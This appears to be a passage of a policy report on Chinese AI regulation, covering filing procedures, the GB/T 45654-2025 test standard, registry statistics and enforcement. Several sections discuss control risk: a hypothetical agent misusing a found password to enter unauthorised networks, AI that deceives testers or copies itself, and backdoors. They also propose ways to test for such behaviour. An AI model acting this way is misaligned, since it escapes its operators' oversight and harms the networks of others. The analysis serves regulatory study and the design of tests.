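| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
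| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it promptly, improve the model and report to the authorities |
| Fines in the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

Some of the draft's requirements would have been nearly impossible to meet. For example, no developer could guarantee that everything its language model wrote was true.

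The change in scope matters most for control risk. The law firm Han Kun (2023) listed it among the main differences from the draft, describing the final text as focused on the domestic public and as excluding research and internal applications. The draft may have had a narrower reach than the English translation suggests, because the Chinese sentence can also be read as covering development only when it leads to a public service. The final text removed this ambiguity by adding an exemption to Article 2.

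The exemption covers companies, industry associations, universities, research institutes, and cultural and professional bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption depends on how they use the model, so a company loses it for any product it launches publicly. The measures also don't cover services offered only to people abroad.

Even the measures' duties on training data apply only if a developer offers a public service. Articles 7 and 8 require lawful data, consent for personal information, and clear instructions for the people who label data. But these articles bind "providers", and a laboratory that never launches a public service is not one. A developer that hopes to launch has a strong reason to comply from the start, since replacing the training data later would mean retraining the model.

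The measures do not define "the public." An app that anyone can download clearly qualifies, but a closed trial with 500 invited outsiders is harder to classify, as is an API sold to ten corporate customers. Under Article 22, a developer can be a provider by offering an API, without running the final product, but the article doesn't settle whether a handful of businesses count as the public.

The exemption makes sense for content risk. A model that nobody outside the organization can use is unlikely to spread rumours or forbidden political material to the public, and researchers need to produce bad answers to study them. The exemption is much harder to justify for control risk, because an agent that gains unauthorized access can do damage before it is launched.

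The exemption lifts only the generative AI measures, however, and leaves the laws on networks, data and personal information in force.

### Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20 was the law's first clause on AI, according to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025). Some members of the National People's Congress Standing Committee, local governments and members of the public proposed the clause, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the CAC's party office as a principal drafter of the amendment, alongside the Standing Committee's legislative staff.

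In *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the state is the subject throughout the article. It supports basic research and key technologies, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". The article's second paragraph adds support for using AI in cybersecurity. The Chinese word for "security" here is again *anquan*, which Geopolitechs translates as "safety".

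Article 20 creates no duty for companies to monitor or assess models, report anything, or do anything else. It is in the chapter on support and promotion, and the chapter on penalties sets no penalty for violating it. Lawyers read it similarly. National Law Review's *CAC Issues Amendment to the Cybersecurity Law of China* (2025) calls the new AI provisions "principle-based".

Zou Xuegeng, a law professor in Beijing, sees more in the clause. He argues in a newspaper article that it gives statutory form to principles previously scattered across rules such as those on deep synthesis and generative AI. Cowhig (2026) translated the article in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*. On that reading, the clause mostly confirms existing regulatory practice, but at a higher legal rank.

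Article 20's legal rank could be useful later, because a departmental rule must implement a higher-ranking measure. The CAC's three AI rules had to rely on laws about networks, data and personal information. Article 20 names AI risk assessment directly and doesn't limit it to content or public services, so a ministry could cite it as the basis for a rule on testing agents before companies use them internally. *China AI Governance Triangle*, a page from the University of Hong Kong's data protection office, predicts that companies will face requirements for AI safety assessments. But Article 20 is very general, and a lawyer could reasonably object that an instruction to the state doesn't authorise a ministry to put new burdens on companies. It also doesn't specify which agency should do the monitoring.

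The law's older articles bind companies and cover systems that the AI rules leave out. Under Article 76, anyone who owns or manages a network is a network operator, so an ordinary company with an internal network qualifies. Article 23 requires operators to guard against unauthorised access, put someone in charge of cybersecurity and keep network logs for at least six months. Article 27 requires them to have an emergency plan and to report any incident that endangers cybersecurity to the authorities.

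The amendment also raised the fines for breaking these duties. The maximum for an ordinary operator had been 100,000 yuan, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). It is now 2 million yuan if the failure has severe consequences, such as a large data leak, and 10 million yuan for operators of critical infrastructure in the most serious cases. A company whose AI agent wrecks a network could face a much larger fine under general cybersecurity law than under any of the CAC's AI rules. But officials would have to show that the company had neglected its duty to protect the network, and the law has no standard for how closely a company should watch an agent it installed itself.

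### Labels and artificial companions

The newer labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, suggest where the CAC is heading. They require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in each file's metadata. They build on the labelling duty in the deep synthesis rules and, according to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, also refer back to the recommendation rules for algorithm filing. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) names labelling as one reason for tougher enforcement this year. Labels help readers recognise fake photographs, but they don't prevent an AI agent from exceeding its permissions.

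The 2026 measures on human-like AI services cover services, such as virtual partners and companions, that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide lasting emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through the measures article by article. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, encourage emotional dependence or manipulate users into harmful decisions. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind users how long they have been talking. If a user seems likely to attempt suicide, the provider must step in and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

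These measures also set user thresholds, which a company can check more easily than its capacity for social mobilisation. A provider must assess its service before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Significant technical changes and risks to national security or the public interest also require an assessment.

Article 3 of the December 2025 draft gave preventing "abuse and loss of control" (防止滥用失控) as an aim of the state's supervision of these services, but this language set no test or duty for providers. The closest thing to a duty to stop a dangerous system is Article 24 of the final measures, which requires a provider that discovers a major safety risk to act, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service.

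An equivalent duty for AI agents would be valuable, but the measures expressly exclude work assistants, customer service and scientific research. Latham & Watkins think the measures probably don't cover internal use or research and development either, because, like earlier rules, they apply to services for the public. Also as in earlier rules, fines are capped at the State Council's limits for departmental rules.

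The CAC is taking the same approach to virtual characters. In April 2026 it was consulting on rules for "digital humans" (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*). Its concerns now extend well beyond forbidden words to addiction, loneliness and emotional manipulation, but it still regulates AI mainly through the services that people encounter.

### One model in four settings

Suppose a Chinese developer trains a language model that can hold conversations and operate other software. The developer could offer the model as a public chatbot, supply it to one company for internal use, keep it in the laboratory, or release its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download.

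All three AI rules apply when the model is offered as a public chatbot. The developer must use lawful training data, verify users' identities, label what the model generates, stop illegal output and answer inspectors' questions. The developer will almost certainly also have to file the algorithm and assess the service's security. If the chatbot offers lasting companionship, the rules on human-like services also apply.

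The developer will probably also have to complete the large-model filing, a term the 2023 measures do not use. Pi and colleagues describe it as a separate track for assessing the model itself, including how controllable it is, before or as the model becomes available to the public or outside developers. The recommendation rules, by contrast, allow a company to file up to ten working days after it starts a service.

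If this chatbot can also run code or make purchases, the duties on its output still apply. None of the three rules expressly requires the developer to limit the model's permissions or to make sure a person can interrupt it. A regulator might try to impose such requirements through the duty to review algorithms regularly, or through the "safe and controllable" safeguards that Article 7 of the deep synthesis rules requires, but neither clause specifies what would make an agent safe.

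Now the developer supplies the model to a single manufacturer, whose staff use it to maintain internal databases. The manufacturer is exempt from the generative AI measures because it doesn't offer the model to the public. The two earlier rules have no such written exemption, but they apply to internet information services, and a tool on a private network probably isn't one. The developer's position is less clear if it provides the model through an API. It might then count as a provider to the public, or as a technical supporter if the deep synthesis rules did apply to the manufacturer's tool.

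The Cybersecurity Law still applies to the manufacturer. If the model finds a password and enters a part of the network it wasn't authorized to access, the company's logs should record the intrusion, and the company would have to report a serious incident to the authorities. To prevent damage, the law requires general protection against intruders, but it doesn't require tests of the model's behaviour or human approval before risky actions. The 2026 official opinions on agents can't close that gap alone because they carry no penalties.

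The law is less clear if the model breaks into another company's network. Article 29 forbids any person or organisation to intrude illegally into someone else's network, and Article 66 lets the police fine an organisation up to one million yuan. It is unclear whether a company has "engaged in" an intrusion that its software carried out against its wishes. The victim could argue that the company provided the means, while the company could answer that the article is about people who attack networks or help others to do so.

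The exemption is clearest in the developer's own laboratory, because Article 2 of the generative AI measures explicitly mentions research and development. The developer does not have to make a filing or complete a security self-assessment under those measures, no matter how capable the model is or how many copies the developer runs. The Cybersecurity Law's general duties still apply to the laboratory's network, as they do to the manufacturer's.

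The newer trial measures on AI ethics review do reach the laboratory. They apply to organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks. According to Latham & Watkins, these organisations must set up ethics committees to review such work, and some high-risk projects also need a review by outside experts. 段 and colleagues describe the measures as turning abstract principles into procedures that others can check. The duty depends on the work, not on offering a public service, so a developer can't avoid it by keeping its model private. The industry ministry leads on these measures, so the clearest AI-specific duty in the laboratory comes from outside the CAC's system.

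Downloadable weights are the hardest case. The generative AI measures don't mention weights or open-source release. They apply to those who provide services that generate content, "including by providing artificial intelligence programmable interfaces or other means". A regulator could argue that posting weights is one of these "other means". The developer could reply that it has published a file, and that the service begins only when somebody runs it.

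The deep synthesis rules might also reach the developer, as a technical supporter of every app built on its model. In the clearer translation at CYRILLA, Article 19 requires technical supporters to follow the same filing procedures as providers. But the rules define a technical supporter only as someone who provides technical support for a service, which probably doesn't describe a developer who has never heard of the app. Pi and colleagues' account of the large-model filing suggests that regulators want to see a model when it reaches outside developers. That would favour filing before release, but the text of the measures doesn't clearly require it.

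Someone who downloads the model and uses it to run a public chatbot becomes a provider, with a provider's duties. A company that runs it internally has the same exemption as the manufacturer. A hobbyist who runs it at home has nothing to file, although the ban on using deep synthesis to make illegal material applies to individuals too.

Dong and Wang (2026) discuss who is responsible along such a chain in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They complain that the rules on human-like services do not make clear who is regulated, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. That distinction would suit open weights. The original developer could test the model before release, while it still controls it, and whoever runs a copy would have to monitor it and shut it down if necessary. The current generative AI measures require a provider to stop illegal output and improve the model when something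 goes wrong, but a developer can do neither for copies on other people's computers.

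## How algorithm filing and the security self-assessment work, and what they can measure

A company whose service meets the public-opinion trigger has to file its algorithm with the CAC. If the service runs on the company's own large generative model, the company normally also goes through large-model filing, which includes official tests. According to Pi and colleagues, regulators use algorithm filing to examine a particular service and its effects on users and society, and large-model filing to examine the underlying model, including its training data, its scale and how controllable it is.

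### Filing an algorithm

The company files online. It first submits information about itself and can file the algorithm only after officials approve that information, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the Guangzhou city government's guide for local companies.

Pi and colleagues list the documents a company submits in the first stage: a business licence, the legal representative's identity document, a signed commitment letter, and the record or licence that every website or app needs to operate in mainland China. The company also names an employee whom the CAC can hold responsible for the algorithm, much as an editor-in-chief is responsible for a newspaper, and proves that it employs that person.

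In the second stage, the company gives the algorithm's name, category, purpose, data sources, architecture and logic, and describes the measures that reduce its risks. For the product, it lists the steps a user takes to reach each function, the number of monthly active users, the controls for personalisation and the protections for minors. A company that only supplies technology to other businesses describes its technical service instead. The company also attaches its security self-assessment and writes a plain-language summary for the public.

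Officials mostly check whether the submission is complete and in order. If they accept it, the CAC issues a filing number. Under the deep synthesis rules, the company must display this number prominently on its website or app and link to the public entry. It has ten working days to report any change to the filed information. If it closes a recommendation service, it has twenty working days to cancel the filing.

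Chinese lawyers disagree about the legal nature of filing. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, argues that this uncertainty has made the system harder to apply, and that the rules leave unclear how much a company must disclose. Liu would treat filing as a factual act by the administration, making it a record rather than a permit. The recommendation rules support this view because they let a company file up to ten working days after its service starts, whereas a permit would be needed beforehand. But Pi and colleagues describe filing as a condition of market access, and some app stores now refuse new apps without a filing number, so for those apps filing works like a permit whatever its legal nature.

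### Seven templates for the self-assessment

The CAC provides a separate self-assessment template for each of seven categories of algorithm. In all seven, the company describes how it reduces risks and protects users' rights. The table, which draws on the comparison by Pi and colleagues, shows what else each template covers.

| Category | What the algorithm does | Further subjects in the template |
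|---|---|---|
| Personalised recommendation | Suggests content or products to each user | Governance of the content ecosystem; diversity of content |
| Information retrieval | Finds and returns information from large collections | Governance of the content ecosystem; diversity of content |
| Content filtering | Detects and removes harmful or illegal material | Governance of the content ecosystem |
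| Ranking and selection | Decides the order in which items appear | Governance of the content ecosystem; diversity of content |
| Scheduling and decision-making | Assigns deliveries, rides or other work | Evaluation of decisions; model security |
| Generative AI, technical support | Supplies generative AI to business clients | Model security; data security |
| Generative AI, service provider | Offers generative AI directly to users | Governance of the content ecosystem; model security; data security |

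The templates for recommendation and ranking focus on bias, manipulation and users' freedom to choose, while the generative AI templates emphasise national security, misinformation and harmful output. The only difference between the two generative templates in this comparison is that the public-facing company has to explain how it governs the content ecosystem.

Algorithm filing has no category for AI agents. A company that offers an agent would presumably use a generative AI template and could describe the agent's permissions under model security. The scheduling template fits agents better in one respect, because it includes an evaluation of the algorithm's decisions and the generative AI templates don't. But the CAC added that template for software that directs couriers and drivers, and an agent that operates other software raises different problems.

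### Large-model filing

Large-model filing starts with the provincial office of the CAC. Under the Guangzhou guide, the procedure has six steps:

1. The company notifies the provincial office and gets a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents according to the form and the assessment criteria.
3. It assesses the model itself, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
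5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model passes, the office sends the case to the central CAC. If not, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and tries again.
6. The central CAC repeats the document review and carries out its own technical review. It then issues a filing number or makes the company start over.

The documents include a safety assessment report, a service agreement, a privacy policy, rules for the workers who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company must also provide two kinds of test account, one with its moderation layer (the filters that block forbidden questions and answers) and one without. Officials can therefore compare what the public would see with what the model produces by itself.

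Companies whose public services call a model that someone else has already filed, for example through an API, can use a lighter procedure called registration (登记). They submit most of the same material but no safety assessment report, and they receive a launch number instead of a filing number.

Pi and colleagues point out that the offline part of large-model filing, with its repeated consultations and tests, has no explicit legal basis. Article 17 of the generative AI measures, which creates the assessment and filing duties, doesn't mention provincial testing, accounts without moderation or a decision before launch. It also sets no deadline for the review and no grounds for refusal, so a company that fails has little in the text to argue from. This vagueness also lets the CAC change what it tests without a new rule.

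It is also uncertain how thoroughly officials can check what they receive. Pi and colleagues worked from published documents, which show how the review should run but not what happens in the provincial offices. Their description of large-model filing as an examination of a model's controllability deserves some caution for the same reason, and also because keyword lists, labelling rules and test questions are mainly evidence about content.

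### The tests in the national standard

The benchmark for large-model filing is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. TC260 prepared it, and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued it with the national standards body. The Chinese text is SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), and CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a full English translation. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, so it is formally voluntary, but a company that ignored it would have trouble getting a filing number. According to its introduction, the standard supports filing and is mainly for services that meet the public-opinion trigger.

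Some of the companies that take the tests helped to write them. The drafting organisations included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, along with universities, China's national cyber emergency response centre and a research institute under the police ministry.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A company must write test questions for every risk, and the minimum number of questions depends on the group.

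| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, damage to the national image, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
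| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, invasion of privacy, damage to reputation | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate content, content too unreliable to help the user | 20 |

The last group covers uses such as medical information, critical infrastructure and automatic control. Even for automatic control, where software may run physical equipment, the two listed risks are that the content is wrong or unhelpful. The list omits the risk that the system does something its operator never asked for.

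These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the whole bank needs at least 2,000, so companies can choose the subjects of the rest. The questions must cover every language and output type the service offers. Companies also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with 200 or more for each risk in the first group and 100 or more for each kind of discrimination. They update the keywords every week and the questions every month.

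| Test | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions from the bank of 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Model's answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |
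| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The first refusal test uses questions about the risks in the first two groups, such as subversion and ethnic discrimination. A company could pass it easily with a model that refused to talk about politics at all. Such a model would fail the second test, which allows at most 15 refusals in 300 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history, beliefs and national heroes.

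Companies also have to check each source of training data, such as a website, a supplier or an open dataset. They take a random sample before collecting data from it and another afterwards. If more than 5 percent of either sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, they may not use the source. They must then filter all the data they keep. The standard defines the forbidden information mainly by the first four groups of risks, so a source that was merely inaccurate could pass.

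The 5 percent limit on data sources and the 90 percent pass rate for answers are in the standard's main text, which gives them a firmer status than the other figures. The refusal rates, question bank sizes, and 96 and 98 percent thresholds are in an appendix of assessment methods labeled "for reference".

A few other clauses come closer to control risk. Companies must regularly check for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They must also separate the computers that train a model from those that run it, monitor for malicious inputs and have emergency measures ready. Services for critical infrastructure or automatic control need protection that matches the danger. But the emergency measures are assessed by reviewing documents and records, so an inspector could confirm that a company has a plan for shutting down a model without seeing anyone test it.

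### What changed from the 2024 document

The standard replaced TC260-003, a technical document that TC260 released in February 2024, but kept the same 31 risks, question bank sizes and pass rates. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is the English translation of TC260-003.

The most interesting difference for control risk is that the 2025 standard leaves out a clause from Section 4 of the 2024 document. That clause told companies to pay attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also mentioned the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

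Deleting the warning had little effect on the self-assessment. The 2024 document required companies to assess themselves against every provision in sections 5 to 8, but the warning was in section 4 and came with no test, threshold or test questions. Both before and after the change, a company could file a model without examining whether the model could copy itself. Neither text includes a reason for the deletion. The drafters may have decided that a general warning did not belong in a standard full of measurable requirements.

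Several other changes made the rules looser or simpler. The 2024 document required companies that built services on someone else's foundation model to choose one that the authorities had on file. The new standard drops this requirement. Companies also no longer have to assess the supply of their chips and software. They used to test 1,000 answers in each of three ways: by people, by keywords and by a classification model. Now they need only two tests, because the standard allows either keywords or a classifier. The 2024 document also required services to act against users who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day, and companies can now set these numbers themselves.

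The old document went into more detail about the assessment report. Three people had to sign an in-house assessment: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal side. Companies could report that they met only some of the requirements if they gave reasons and a plan. The new standard has no such instructions but explains how an assessor should check each requirement, including which records to sample.

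The 2025 standard is stricter in other places. A sample of 4,000 training items used to be enough for all the data together. The standard now requires 4,000 for each type of data, so a model trained on text, images and video needs at least 12,000. It also adds a search for backdoors and rules for models that run on a phone or other device. CSET questions how far officials can enforce the more demanding parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

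### What 1,000 answers can reveal

If a company samples 1,000 answers and needs 90 percent of them to be acceptable, the model can fail 100 times and still pass. This is less lenient than it sounds because the questions are about the 31 risks, which makes them harder than what most users ask. SAMR also defines the model's content as its direct output, before any other processing, so the finished service's filters may catch many of the 100 failures.

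A sample of this size measures common failures well. If each answer is an independent draw, a model with a true failure rate of 12 percent on such questions has only about a 3 percent chance of passing, while a model with a rate of 8 percent has about a 99 percent chance. A company whose model fails can find the bad answers, retrain the model and test it again.

The standard sets no separate pass rate for each risk, so a model can pass overall despite a serious weakness in one area. For example, one group of seven risks covers other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. A company could write the minimum of 20 questions on each of these risks, or 140 in a bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 70 of them. The model could fail all 70 and still pass if it did well on the other subjects.

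Companies also write their own questions. The standard requires one bank of questions for the assessment and suggests using another to improve the model during training, but it doesn't require companies to keep the two separate. A model trained on the assessment questions will get an inflated score. The CAC's own tests are a useful check on this, particularly if companies don't know the questions in advance.

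Rare behaviour is much harder to detect with this method. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 5,000 runs. Each run then has a 0.9998 chance of going well, so a tester would miss the behaviour in 1,000 independent runs about 82 percent of the time (0.9998^1,000). The tester would need about 15,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If the public then used the model a million times a day, the behaviour would occur about 200 times a day.

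Even when the behaviour does appear, it makes almost no difference to the score. A single failure in 1,000 still leaves a pass rate of 99.9 percent. Using a pass rate is sensible for offensive answers, since one more or one fewer hardly changes the harm, but it makes little sense for an agent that breaks into another company's server, where a single case could be a disaster.

### Questions that never prompt the behaviour

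The calculation above overstates the chance of detecting the behaviour, because it assumes that every run has the same small chance of showing it. An agent has to find a password before it can misuse one, so if no test question gives the model a network, a log file and a password, the chance of seeing the behaviour is zero, however large the sample.

Question-and-answer tests suit content risk because a bad answer in the test closely resembles the harm itself, and an assessor can judge the answer from the text alone. The companies and the CAC also know roughly which subjects cause trouble, so they can write questions about those subjects.

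An AI agent can take a harmful action even when the text it produces is harmless. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model, the environment it acts on, and the "harness", which is the software that gives the model its tools and enforces its permissions. The same model can be safe in one harness and dangerous in another. For example, a model can't damage files if its harness doesn't let it write to them. An ordinary safety test checks only the model's answer and leaves out the environment and most of the harness.

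Their own test instead puts a model in an isolated workspace of office files and gives it a series of requests, beginning with harmless ones. After each turn they compare the files with the earlier versions, and they count a failure only if the model has put a file into a specified unsafe state. A model that promises to follow the rules while weakening an approval procedure would fail. A user asks for the risky change in these scenarios, so this is not a direct test of an agent acting against its operator. But checking the environment instead of the answer would work for control risk too.

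The Chinese standard samples questions and doesn't require long tasks, so it may miss the agent that starts by fixing a slow database and reaches the password only after forty ordinary steps. It also relies on models behaving the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true of an AI able to deceive humans, a risk the 2024 document warned about.

### Using large-model filing for other tests

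The CAC could probably adapt large-model filing to control risk. Officials already get access to a model before the public does, and have accounts that bypass the company's filters. The provincial office can send a model back for changes. An agency building a testing programme for dangerous AI from scratch would want all of these powers.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. They accept that current Chinese rules mainly target content and security problems rather than catastrophes, but they see the pre-release assessments, continuous monitoring and numerical thresholds as a foundation for testing for more severe dangers. They recommend that regulators require evaluations of catastrophic risk, and that leading developers maintain "frontier safety policies", which commit a developer in advance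 to specific safety measures if its model reaches a specified level of dangerous capability.

The 90 percent threshold in GB/T 45654-2025 measures how often a model's answers are acceptable, whereas a capability threshold would measure what the model can do, such as copying itself to another computer. A model could become far more capable without any change in its pass rate. Zhang and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they read the standard's thresholds as evidence that regulators are willing to impose standards based on capability. The thresholds are still a useful precedent, because they show that Chinese regulators will set numerical requirements and expect companies to meet them.

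To test for control risk, the CAC would have to observe a model's actions as well as its answers to questions. It could place the model in a sealed copy of a company network, leave a password where the model might find it, and give it an ordinary maintenance job. Testers would try to stop the model halfway through, then read the logs to see whether it had used the password. They would have to run long tasks many times and investigate every failure instead of averaging the results. This would require engineers and computing power, and the CAC has relied on outside experts for technical knowledge even when writing its rules.

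Timing would limit the value of such a test. Large-model filing begins only when a company wants to offer a model to the public, so the test would miss models still in the laboratory. Companies also change their models after filing. The standard calls for companies to repeat their own assessment after an "important" update, but doesn't define "important".

The CAC would also have to reconsider registration, the lighter procedure for services that call a model already on file. A company could take a filed chatbot model, connect it to a tool that runs commands on other computers, and offer the result as an agent. Under the Guangzhou guide, the company wouldn't have to submit a safety assessment report, even though the model that officials had tested could now do far more harm.

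## What registry data and enforcement cases show about the system in use

By November 2025 the CAC's public registry listed 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations. Pi and colleagues counted them to compare the registry with Britain's registry of algorithms used by government bodies. They read the rules, templates and official guidance for both systems, then analysed the public entries. The CAC released the Chinese entries in batches, as Word documents, so anyone studying them had to compile them by hand.

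Companies that offer generative AI directly to users account for 67.3 percent of the registry's entries, and companies that supply it to other businesses account for another 20 percent. The CAC built the registry for recommendation feeds, but nearly all the growth since mid-2023 has come from generative AI.

About 76 percent of the organisations have filed only one algorithm. Tencent has filed the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance (23), Baidu (19), the computer-vision company SenseTime (16) and Xiaobing (14), a chatbot company that began inside Microsoft. Together, these five companies account for less than 2 percent of all entries, so the CAC has to keep track of thousands of small companies as well as the large ones.

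DeepSeek has two entries. The first appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months before the company launched the model that made it famous. Tencent has more than 32, which reflects how many products it runs and doesn't measure how capable its models are.

### Why smaller totals circulate

The press also reports much lower figures. For example, China Daily's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* counts only generative AI services that have completed large-model filing, whereas Pi and colleagues counted every filed algorithm. The CAC keeps a separate total for registration, the lighter procedure for apps that call a model already on file.

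| What the total counts | End of 2025 | 31 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All filed algorithms | 5,822 (November) | No published update |
| Generative AI services with a large-model filing | 748 | 1,245 |
| Apps and functions registered with local offices | 435 | 955 |

The end-of-2025 figures for services and apps come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The October figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of new filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The October figure for services is consistent with the "more than 1,300" that the agency's director gave in December.

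If 67.3 percent of the 5,822 algorithms belong to generative services, that is about 3,900 algorithms, compared with fewer than 1,200 filings and registrations at the end of 2025. The different procedures may not explain the whole gap. Part of it probably arose because providers of face-swapping and voice tools had to file their algorithms before the generative AI measures existed. One product can also use several algorithms.

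None of the totals shows how many AI agents are in use. Of the 133 services that completed large-model filing in September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China singled out three that run on phones and one that imitates human interaction, but it did not say how many were agents.

### What the public part of a filing leaves out

A public entry gives the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, its main purpose and the filing number. Only the regulator sees the company's self-assessment, its data sources and the technical details. An outsider can therefore confirm that a chatbot is on file, but can't tell how easily it passed its tests, what tools it can operate, or whether anyone checked that a person could stop it.

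The lists also contain only successful filings. It is hard to judge how demanding the review is without knowing how many filings were refused and why.

Filings have at least become easier to look up. On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single system for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services and closed the old algorithm registry, according to its announcement. Pi and colleagues had found no way to search the old entries online. The new site lets people search by company, filing name or filing number, according to the technology news site IT Home. That helps people who already know which company to look for, but neither the CAC's announcement nor IT Home's report mentions publishing more of what companies submit.

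Britain publishes much more about each algorithm, including impact assessments and measures to reduce risk. But its registry had only about eighty records by 2025, and no regulator verifies them. In its entry for a tool that grades the risk of domestic abuse, one police force promised an impact assessment before deployment. Three years later, Pi and colleagues found that the force had put the tool on hold but had not added the assessment or updated the entry.

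China's registry could still be useful after an accident. Apps already on the market must display the name and number of the filed or registered model they use. If a filed model turned out to be dangerous, officials could probably use their records to find many of the public apps built on it and order them to stop. Pi and colleagues mention proposals to link registries with incident reports for this kind of tracing, though in a discussion of Britain. Tracing would not work for internal agents or private copies of a downloadable model, which nobody has to file.

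### Local subsidies for filing

Some local governments pay companies that file successfully. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, ten times the recommendation rules' maximum fine for failing to file. Local governments use the payments to attract AI companies as well as encourage compliance.

They also advertise the results. *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026), published by the Beijing Municipal Government, reports that the city has over 200 filed models, or 30 percent of the national total, and 147 registered applications.

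This creates a possible conflict of interest, because the provincial offices that run the first tests answer partly to party committees, which may want more filings to boast about. There is no public evidence that any office has relaxed its tests for this reason, and the central CAC repeats the review. Paying companies for each algorithm could also tempt them to split one product into several filings, but 76 percent of organisations have only one entry, which suggests that this is not common.

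The subsidies may help small companies pay for compliance. But they reward a company for getting onto the registry, so they give it no reason to run tests that filing doesn't require.

### Penalties for missing filings and labels

The threat of losing access to app stores gives companies a stronger reason to file than the fine does. According to Pi and colleagues, some stores have removed noncompliant apps on regulators' instructions, though they don't name the apps or give dates. They write that failing to file can also lead to fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the people responsible.

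Labelling cases are much better documented. The law firm Bird & Bird's *China TMT* describes a significant increase in AI enforcement in the last two months of 2025, soon after the labelling measures took effect. On 25 November the CAC announced action against a group of mobile apps for breaking the measures. According to Digital Policy Alert, it issued warnings, ordered corrections and had apps removed from app stores. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reports that officials also shut apps down.

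The next round of enforcement targeted the people who posted the material. According to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026), regulators announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in February 2026. The violations included invented stories and impersonation of public figures as well as missing labels. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, gives a figure of more than 98,000 accounts by early May. Some accounts may be counted in both figures.

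The most prominent case came on 28 April 2026 and involved three ByteDance products: Jianying, the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut; Maoxiang, an app for creating and talking to virtual characters; and Jimeng AI, which generates images and video. According to *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026), inspectors had found that all three failed to label AI-generated content effectively. Local offices summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problem, issued warnings and punished the staff responsible.

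According to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026), the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI measures and the labelling measures. The Cybersecurity Law could have allowed heavier penalties than the two departmental rules alone. But Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the punishments, so it isn't clear whether anybody paid a fine.

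### Slop, fakes and pornographic "agents"

The largest campaign, run by the CAC against misuse of AI, targeted content. By 2 September 2026, when Xinhua carried the CAC's account of the campaign's second phase, officials and platforms had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps.

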